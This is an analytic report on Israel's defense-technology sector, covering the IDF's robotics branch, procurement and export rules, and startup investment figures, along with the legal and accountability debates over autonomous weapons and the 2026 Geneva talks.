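Companies could benefit if the branch becomes a buyer. A drone maker may now have to deal with the Ground Forces, DDR&D, the procurement directorate and perhaps Military Intelligence. As a single customer, the branch could write one set of requirements for all the services and combine their small orders into a large one. This would help startups most, because they cannot afford a sales team for every office.

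Having a single customer would also be risky, because its refusal could shut a company out of the Israeli market. Now, a company that fails to persuade the Ground Forces can still approach the Navy. If the services keep their own budgets, the branch may only be one more office to persuade. No company appears to have voiced these hopes or fears in public, so they are guesses based on how the IDF buys now.

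### The Tel Aviv conference

About 3,000 people attended the opening of DefenseTech Week at Tel Aviv University on 2 December, according to Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026). The ministry considers it the largest such conference Israel has had, according to *Israel* (2026), from the German defense publisher CPM Defence Network. The speakers and guests included Boaz Levy, the chairman of IAI; Bezhalel Machlis, Elbit's chief executive; Matthew Steckman, the president of the American autonomous-weapons maker Anduril; and a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The Israeli press mostly quoted officials, so its coverage of the conference shows more about what the state wants than about what companies think.

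Baram gave companies a reason to expect more research money. He said Israel had used a large part of its "technological surprises" in three years of war and would invest massively in new ones. He also promised investment in capabilities underground, at sea and under the sea, with an emphasis on autonomous and unmanned systems. The naval investment should interest Elbit and IAI more than startups, which seldom build ships or submarines.

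Robot makers will have to compete for the research budget. Aminov's technology priorities included robotics and autonomous systems, directed-energy weapons, quantum technology, and space and propulsion, Israel National News reported. His operational priorities included strikes deep inside enemy territory and affordable defenses against ballistic missiles. Some of this work could use robots, but much of the money will probably go to missiles and lasers.

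Zamir warned that AI was allowing Israel's enemies to narrow technology gaps that had taken decades to establish, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also said Israel needed "both a large and smart military." Companies often present robots as a way to manage with fewer soldiers, but Zamir seems to want more soldiers and more robots, which will compete for the same money.

### Shield AI and other business moves

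Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that lets unmanned aircraft fly and work together without satellite navigation or constant communications. Bob Harward, an executive vice president, said at the conference that the company was "expanding now" and hinted that an Israeli office might open in early 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shield looking to expand to Israel amid push for autonomous warfare*. The company already runs its Middle East business from Abu Dhabi and has an office in Riyadh.

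Harward said Shield AI was talking to all the large contractors, Gold, the military services and smaller defense companies. He was interested in Israeli simulations, aircraft and AI, but named no partner and announced no contract. The phrase "push for autonomous warfare" is the newspaper's, and he did not mention the branch in his published remarks.

Harward suggested that Shield AI's X-BAT, a jet-powered unmanned aircraft with a range of about 2,000 miles that takes off vertically without a runway, might one day fly with the Israeli Air Force. He argued that F-35s may soon be unable to enter some heavily defended areas. Harward has a commercial interest in that argument, and Israel is buying another squadron of F-35s, so the IDF evidently doubts the F-35 less than he does. Shield AI expects to make the X-BAT for around $27 million each, about four times the cost of the IDF's entire 2025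 order for 5,000 attack drones but far less than the cost of a fighter jet.

Shield AI, an American company, could be a partner or a rival for Israeli firms. Its Hivemind software does some of the same work as Elbit's Dominion-X, but Shield AI might also buy from a small Israeli firm with good simulation software.

In September, the Defense and Finance ministries chose Adir Capital and Sling Capital to run state-backed venture funds for defense technology (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense, finance ministries announce defense-tech capital fund tenders*). In October, Ondas and the American data company Palantir founded Regna AI, which will rely partly on Ondas's 1,000 employees in Israel (Globes' *Ondas, Palantir launch joint AI company* (2026)). In November, the venture capital firm Fusion began offering defense startups up to $2 million each (The Jerusalem Post's *Fusion launches defense-tech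 fund with $2M startup backing*).

Ondas invested $1 billion in Israel over the past year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ondas bets big on Israel with $1b. investment over past year*. Most of that year came before the Haifa speech. The state venture funds must also have been in preparation for months, because the ministries held a tender for them. Regna and the Fusion fund started after the speech, but the timing alone is poor evidence of a connection.

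### Short-term orders and other complaints

On the day the Tel Aviv conference opened, senior figures from defense-technology companies discussed the local market at a separate Globes business conference. They complained that there was "not always long-term thinking" and that in the defense establishment "everything is here and now," Globes reported. Baram had promised in August to support long-term contracts, but four months later they were evidently still not satisfied.

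The next morning, Zilberman, the IDF's planning chief, described a similar problem from the army's side. He said the IDF had to be ready to fight now, restore its capabilities and build the army it would need in five and ten years, all at once, according to ynet. His remarks, though not a reply to the executives, help explain their experience, since an army with three competing goals will usually pay for the most urgent one first. The ministry can plan ahead when it wants to, as its multi-year munitions orders from Elbit show, but an unsettled budget makes this harder.

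Eitan Mandel, who heads the defense division of the Manufacturers Association of Israel, does not think the state is slow. He said in November that before the war Israel took about two years to turn a military need into a product, compared with eight to ten in the United States, and that it now sometimes takes weeks. Mandel's job is to promote these companies, and a few weeks is probably only enough to modify an existing product. But his claim is compatible with the executives' complaint, because a ministry can buy what it needs this month very quickly and still give manufacturers no idea what it will order next year.

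The ministry has heard other complaints in private. Companies including Xtend, SmartShooter, Kela, Ondas and Esh-Tech raised "key challenges" at Baram's August meeting, according to Israel National News' *Israel doubles defense-tech orders amid wartime buildup* (2026), but the ministry did not say what they were. Baram told the companies that he wanted competition to keep prices down and partnerships to build small companies' technology into large systems. He expected every company to respect this balance under the ministry's code of ethics. That may have been a warning to large contractors not to take advantage of their smaller partners, although he accused nobody. The startups are unlikely to have wanted lower prices, since some drone makers had already found the 2025 tender unprofitable.

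Small companies also seem to have struggled to win orders after pilot projects. Two thirds of the startups in the ministry's INNOFENSE pilot program had received no follow-on order by the end of 2025. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some may have finished their tests only recently and others may have had products that did not work. The terms of the ministry's Green Lane on intellectual property and prompt payment suggest that ownership of inventions and late payment had been problems too. But the payment promise covers only startups with ten or fewer employees, so a startup that outgrows that limit to deliver its first large order loses the promise just when a late payment would hurt it most.

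Reserve duty is another likely problem, since the war has kept many reservists in uniform for months. A ten-person startup loses a tenth of its staff when one engineer is called up. But reservists also see what soldiers lack, and some have founded companies as a result. It is unclear how much work defense startups have lost to call-ups, or whether the ministry has offered them any relief.

### Exports and foreign parts

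Under a 2007 law, an Israeli company generally needs one license from the Defense Ministry to market weapons or other controlled products to a foreign customer and another to ship them. The law also covers know-how, so a startup cannot avoid it simply by opening an American factory. The ministry is a potential buyer of a startup's drones and also decides which foreign customers can buy them.

At the conference, Baram described a "dilemma" over whether and when to share new capabilities with foreign partners, and what Israel should keep for itself. A company with an exceptionally good product could therefore find it harder to export than one with an ordinary product. Startups would suffer most from being refused permission to export, because the IDF's orders are often too small to support them. It is unclear how many applications the ministry turns down or how long the others take.

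The ministry's general policy favors exports, and the strategy Baram presented in August included raising them. Zilberman said in Tel Aviv that Israel has also formed secret defense ties with more than five new countries since October 2023. Some of these countries may become customers, though he did not mention sales.

Foreign governments also create obstacles. Levy, the IAI chairman, accused France in October of placing an embargo on Israel to promote French industry, according to ynet. French arms makers do compete with Israel's, but the French government has also objected to Israel's conduct in Gaza, so commerce is probably not the only reason. At the Eurosatory exhibition near Paris in June, Israeli companies had to hide their attack weapons and show only defensive products, sometimes only on video. Ondas displayed Israeli technology for both attack and defense under its American name,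 and visitors were very interested, ynet reported. Being able to exhibit under an American name gives Israeli founders another reason to sell to an American company.

Reliance on foreign parts seems to worry the ministry more than the companies. Baram told the startups in August that Israel could not depend on "a supply chain we do not control." A drone maker has reason to replace cheap Chinese parts only if the ministry pays more for each drone.

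Some investors want the ministry to move faster on this. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Yitz Applbaum, chairman of the venture fund Kinetica, wrote in Globes on 29 November that Israel had two years to achieve real independence in munitions before American military aid ends in 2028. They urged the Defense Ministry to act before American capital went elsewhere. Both invest in defense technology and would presumably profit if the ministry followed their advice. But they addressed their appeal to the ministry almost three months after the Haifa speech, which suggests that investors expect the ministry to make these decisions.

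### Has money followed the announcements?

Estimates of investment in Israeli defense startups differ by a factor of three. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense-tech investment set to nearly triple to $1 billion in 2026* reports Mandel's estimates. An unnamed defense official gave JNS (2026) much higher figures for startups that work with the ministry. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel shifts toward ‘Defense-Tech Nation’ as start-ups surge to $3b. in funding* gives an earlier total.

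| Who gave the figure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandel, November 2026 | $360 million | About $1 billion expected |
| Unnamed defense official | About $1 billion | Nearly $3 billion so far |
| The Jerusalem Post, July 2026 | About a third of the 2026 figure | $3 billion |

Mandel may have counted only companies that make weapons, while the official may have included any startup that sells to the ministry. Aminov's figures are closer to the official's. He said the $5 billion in stock market listings and acquisitions in 2026 was four times the previous year's total for funding rounds and listings, which implies about $1.25 billion in 2025. This is not a fair measure of growth because he counted acquisitions only in 2026 and funding rounds only in 2025.

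All three estimates in the table show investment roughly tripling, so the growth is probably real whatever the correct total. The newspaper reported the increase in July, two months before Zamir announced the branch in Haifa. He had first mentioned a robotics corps only at the end of June, too late to explain much of the increase. The Administration had existed since the beginning of 2025 and could have encouraged some investors, but its influence would be very hard to separate from that of the ministry's growing orders.

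Lital Leshem, managing director of the investment firm Protego Ventures, gave three other reasons for the growth of defense technology. The war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do, defense budgets were rising around the world, and changes in regulation and procurement had made it easier for startups to enter the market. The first two would have drawn money to Israeli companies even if the IDF had announced nothing. Foreign orders also suggest that the growth does not depend on the IDF alone. In August, for example, the Pentagon accepted Xtend's US-made weapons package for its large drone program, according to The Jerusalem Post's *XTEND US's X-Strike enters Pentagon Drone Dominance Program*.

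Leshem said that working with DDR&D and the IDF gave a company a significant endorsement, but that it also needed a clear path to foreign markets. About 99 percent of Protego's investors are American, and some worry that boycotts and sanctions could prevent Israeli companies from selling in the United States and Europe. Such investors probably care more about a Pentagon contract than about how the IDF organizes its headquarters. Israelis have been slower to invest, but Shimon Tsentsiper of Ace Capital Partners predicted in June that they would do so "in the coming years," according to Globes.

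Quarterly figures would be a better test. If investment in Israeli defense startups rose faster after September than investment in American and European ones, the branch might be part of the reason. It is too early to make this comparison, and a single large deal could distort it.

### Predictions about military AI

Some executives and investors have strong opinions about autonomous weapons in general, but little of what they say is about the branch. In June, Alon Lifshitz argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Physical AI is rewriting the rules of war* that Israel had the hardware and the engineers but lacked software that could make autonomous machines reliable in large numbers. He wanted "smarter drones" that work without satellite navigation or communications, and better simulations for testing them. Elbit, Xtend and eyesAtop already sell some software of this kind, so the gap may be smaller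 than he suggested. But he also warned about American competition, naming Shield AI, which six months later was looking for Israeli partners in simulation and AI.

The same month, Judith Hocherman-Frommer of Ondas told a Globes conference that the future belonged to swarms coordinated by onboard AI. Ondas sells drones, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction.

Applbaum made the boldest prediction, writing in *Even bigger than the cyber revolution* that investors would sell or list Israeli defense companies for hundreds of billions of dollars in the next few years, and that these companies would displace today's large contractors. By his count, Israel's cybersecurity industry produced nearly $100 billion in such deals in five years. At the rate Aminov reported for defense startups in 2026, reaching even $200 billion would take about 40 years.

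## How much may the machines decide, and who answers for it?

Israeli companies already sell machines that move and look for targets with little human help. The makers or the trade press report that a person still approves each strike for most of the newer attack weapons, but no published Israeli rule seems to require this. Israel opposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva, which ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028.

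### Moving, finding targets and striking

The word "autonomous" covers at least three abilities, and a machine can have one without the others. Most of the systems the IDF is known to have bought are autonomous only in movement, if at all. Xtend's tap-to-fly drones are one example. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s Navy is preparing for a future with robot-operated ships*, the Navy is moving toward a semi-autonomous fleet and has reportedly used autonomous vessels in recent years, though it is unclear when it will have swarms at sea.

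Autonomous target finding means software searches the images from a camera or other sensor and marks whatever resembles a target. A mistake at this stage can kill someone even if a soldier makes the final decision, because the soldier may look only at what the software has marked.

The ability to strike autonomously is the most disputed. The operator of a remotely controlled drone decides when to attack. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains that an autonomous weapon may instead receive an area and a description of its targets in advance, then choose and attack them without further approval. Such a weapon does not need AI. Shephard Media's *Israel sets up new department to boost development of AI and autonomy* gives IAI's Harpy as an example of Israeli expertise in autonomy, and the Harpy only has to recognize a radar signal.

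Jamming makes the boundaries harder to draw. If an operator approves a strike on a truck and the radio link fails two seconds later, a drone that keeps following the truck is carrying out a human decision, but the operator can no longer call off the attack if the truck drives into a crowd. If the link fails before the operator has approved anything, the drone must either hold its fire or attack without permission. Armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam their drones, so suppliers have to design for both situations. Controlling a drone through a fiber-optic cable avoids jamming but limits the drone's range.

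### Zamir's two speeches

Zamir went furthest in December 2024, when he still ran the Defense Ministry. He said the future battlefield would allow mixed swarms of soldiers and machines, or "fully autonomous units operating as one, capable of making their own decisions," The Jewish Press reported. The ministry published most of this passage in *AI isn't just another innovation*. Zamir admitted that it might sound visionary, but he expected AI robots to dominate the battlefield in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner.

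At the same summit, Weingold promised to bring AI "to the edge," according to All Israel News' *Top Israeli defense official says AI a 'game changer' for future warfare* (2024). Engineers use the phrase for software that runs on the device itself. A drone that runs its software on board can keep working when it loses contact with its operator, which most kinds of autonomy in combat require.

In Haifa in September 2026, Zamir spoke more modestly of machines on independent missions. Suppliers can tell from that description where the soldiers will be, but not who will decide to fire.

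Zamir's 2024 speech is fairly good evidence that he wants machines to make some decisions, but he did not say which ones. Units that operate "as one" would have to decide which of them searches each street and which replaces a lost drone, and Elbit already sells software for this. They might also decide whom to shoot, but the speech was not specific enough for a company to write a specification from it. The Jewish Press added that human specialists carefully guided Israeli drones in attacks at that time.

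### Which weapons wait for a person?

Israeli companies make weapons at both ends of the range.

| System | What the machine does itself | Who decides to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Elbit's TerminaThor | Releases up to six bomblets, one at a time | An operator, before each engagement |
| Elbit's Dominion-X | Coordinates drones and recognizes probable targets | A person, according to Elbit |
| IAI's Harop | Circles over an area | An operator, who can also call off the attack |
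| IAI's Harpy | Finds an enemy radar and dives into it | Nobody after launch |
| Rafael's Trophy | Detects an incoming missile and fires at it | Nobody during the engagement |

The table makes the evidence for human approval look stronger than it is. For TerminaThor, Rozouvan cited no document, only "Janes understands," a phrase the publisher uses for its own information. For Dominion-X, the only sources are Elbit's officials. SecurityLab noted only that Elbit does not claim the machine itself decides to use a weapon. In either case, the approval could be just an instruction to soldiers, which an army can change overnight, or a technical lock, which the maker may be able to remove in an update if it is software.

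The Harpy and Trophy show that Israel has for decades accepted machines that attack without a person approving each attack, at least in narrow circumstances. Both attack objects that are hard to confuse with civilians and much easier to recognize than a gunman in a street where many people wear no uniform. However, a radar attacked by the Harpy can also stand next to a house.

*New AI Division In IDF*, an article on the trade site Autonomy Global, describes the IDF's new AI division as keeping strict human oversight of decision-support software. It also reports that the IDF has used a program called Fire Factory to assign aircraft and unmanned systems to already approved targets. If this is accurate, the IDF can separate the approval of a target from the choice of the machine that attacks it. The approval may then be hours old when a drone arrives, and civilians may have entered the targeted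 building since.

### Israeli rules and what is secret

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to Israel whatever weapon it uses. It requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions to protect civilians, and avoid attacks that would cause them excessive harm.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Israel never joined the treaty. It has told earlier meetings of the Geneva talks that its military lawyers review new weapons anyway, but it does not publish the reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers have examined a particular drone swarm, what tests they relied on, or whether they have ever rejected a product.

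Israel also seems to have no published policy on how much a weapon may decide. The United States has a public directive, updated in 2023, which requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase is vague, but companies at least know that an official will ask about it. The IDF and the ministry may well have an equivalent that only suppliers with a security clearance can read.

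The public tender regulations cover how the ministry chooses a supplier, and the Green Lane terms cover matters such as payment and quality certification. Neither set of contract rules specifies how often target-recognition software may be wrong, who may change the list of targets, or whether a drone has to record its actions. Most of these questions hardly arise for the hand-flown drones the IDF ordered in 2025, but they matter a great deal for Digital Bat's autonomous swarms. It is unclear whether Digital Bat's specification requires a person to approve every strike.

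Software updates are another gap in legal review. A review examines a weapon as it exists on a certain day, while startups may update their software every few weeks. A better camera driver probably doesn't matter legally, but a retrained target-recognition model could behave quite differently from the one the lawyers saw. The ministry has not said publicly when an update requires a new review.

### The Geneva talks

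Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a list of elements for a possible agreement, and adopted the list on 4 September 2026.

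The experts first had to agree on a definition. Their 31 August draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator, according to a machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Africa wanted the draft to say "positively identify," to add some certainty that the target was the right one. The draft would not cover a drone that flies itself but waits for permission to attack, though it would probably cover the Harpy.

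The group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the final text a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text confirms that the law of war applies, calls for "control and human judgment," and includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. It also affirms, as the International Committee of the Red Cross put it, that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

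None of this amounts to a human in the loop. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly." Indirect control presumably includes setting an area, a time limit and a type of target before launch. An army could comply with the text and still let a weapon select its own targets within those limits. ThePrint reported that the March draft had asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control," wording that was hardly stricter.

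Several governments regretted what the experts had removed in the last week. Much of it would have affected manufacturers directly:

- Brazil and Ireland missed the requirement that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their actions be traceable.
- Ireland also wanted legal reviews after a system had been modified.
- Norway wanted a person to authorize important changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
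- The Red Cross wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that attack people.

Austria blamed "a few delegations" for late changes but did not name them, so it is unclear whether Israel was involved. The United States and France said reviews of modified weapons needed more discussion. Three days before the experts finished cutting the draft, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

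The review conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war, and that the experts will report back in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on actual rules. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

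### Israel's position

In a brief statement in September, Israel's delegate called the convention "the most appropriate forum to continue our discussion." He stressed that the outcome "does not prejudge the nature of our agreed recommendations," a diplomatic way of saying that nobody should treat the list as the beginning of a treaty. He said Israel was ready to continue constructive discussion in whatever form the members chose, but he did not give its view of human control.

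About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted, Stanciuc wrote. The Jerusalem Post's headline overstated Israel's position by describing it as opposed to the talks themselves, since Israel had offered to continue them and the final decision needed its consent.

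*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. The larger number must include countries outside the convention. But the opponents include several of the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, and Singapore said in September that a treaty without them would hardly be effective.

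Israel's likely reasons are that it fights often, has a small population, and exports a great deal of military technology. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* gives another reason in its title, which applies to any army that expects its opponents to ignore the rules.

The result means Israeli companies face no new international limits before 2028, and possibly none after that, but their customers could still impose some. Germany and Greece, which both buy Israeli arms, joined Brazil's statement on 31 August calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an agreement. If either country wrote requirements like the draft's into its arms purchases, an Israeli company would have to meet them to win the contract, even if the Israeli government opposed them.

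### Critics and replies

Edwards reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The main fear is that software will mistake a civilian for a fighter, perhaps because of an innocent movement, and repeat the error wherever an army uses the same program.

There is little public evidence that Israel has used fully autonomous weapons against people. Stanciuc reports that campaigners say armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. But Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) gives Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons in battle and mentions Gaza only for harm linked to military AI more broadly. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few instances but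 were not in widespread use.

Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and a tired soldier with alerts arriving every few seconds may approve nearly all of them. An army that buys swarms to save manpower will be tempted to assign too few people to check the alerts. Approval is meaningful only if the soldier has enough time and information to refuse, and no Israeli body has published a minimum for either.

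Critics also object that armies use wars, including the one in Gaza, as testing grounds. The best defense of companies that sell "battle-tested" products is that some faults appear only in combat. That is a good argument for testing a bulldozer's steering near the border but a poor one for testing target recognition in an inhabited city, where the people at risk from an error have not agreed to that risk.

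Zamir usually replies that robots save lives. This is convincing for soldiers, since no crew dies when an empty armored vehicle hits a mine. But remote control protects the crew equally well, so this is an argument for unmanned systems, not for letting them decide when to shoot. The need for speed is a better argument for autonomy. It is why Trophy fires automatically, and a defense against dozens of drones at once may have to do the same.

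Supporters also claim that machines reduce human error. Russia went further in Geneva, saying that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm under the law of war. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and a small drone carries far less explosive than an aircraft's bomb. These advantages may not reduce civilian deaths if the army attacks more often, and cheap, precise weapons make it easier to strike targets that were once not worth a bomb. Neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published error rates that would help settle the question.

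### Who answers for a mistake?

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, responsibility could fall on the commander who sent it, the soldier who set up its mission or, potentially, the company that wrote its software, according to The Jerusalem Post. Britain told the experts in Geneva that the human is always the accountable agent: "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human." Few disagree, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the same principle in March. The principle rules out holding the machine accountable, but it does not settle which person should be.

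The March draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control." Such a chain runs from a general to a soldier and does not include a programmer at Kela or Elbit. France acknowledged in September that the experts still had to work out how accountability would function in practice.

A 1952 Israeli law, since amended, exempts the state from civil liability for combat operations, but it is unclear whether a private manufacturer could rely on a similar defense. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, can protect a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. That case concerned the design of a helicopter door. The defense is harder to apply to a program that learns from data, because no specification can list everything the program will do.

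The requirement for human approval helps the companies. If the software marks a farmer as a gunman and a soldier approves the strike, the maker can argue that the soldier made the mistake. To answer that argument, an investigator would need a record of what the sensors detected, what the software recommended and how long the soldier had to decide. The Geneva experts dropped traceability from their text. The ministry could still demand such records in its contracts, but it has not said whether it already does.
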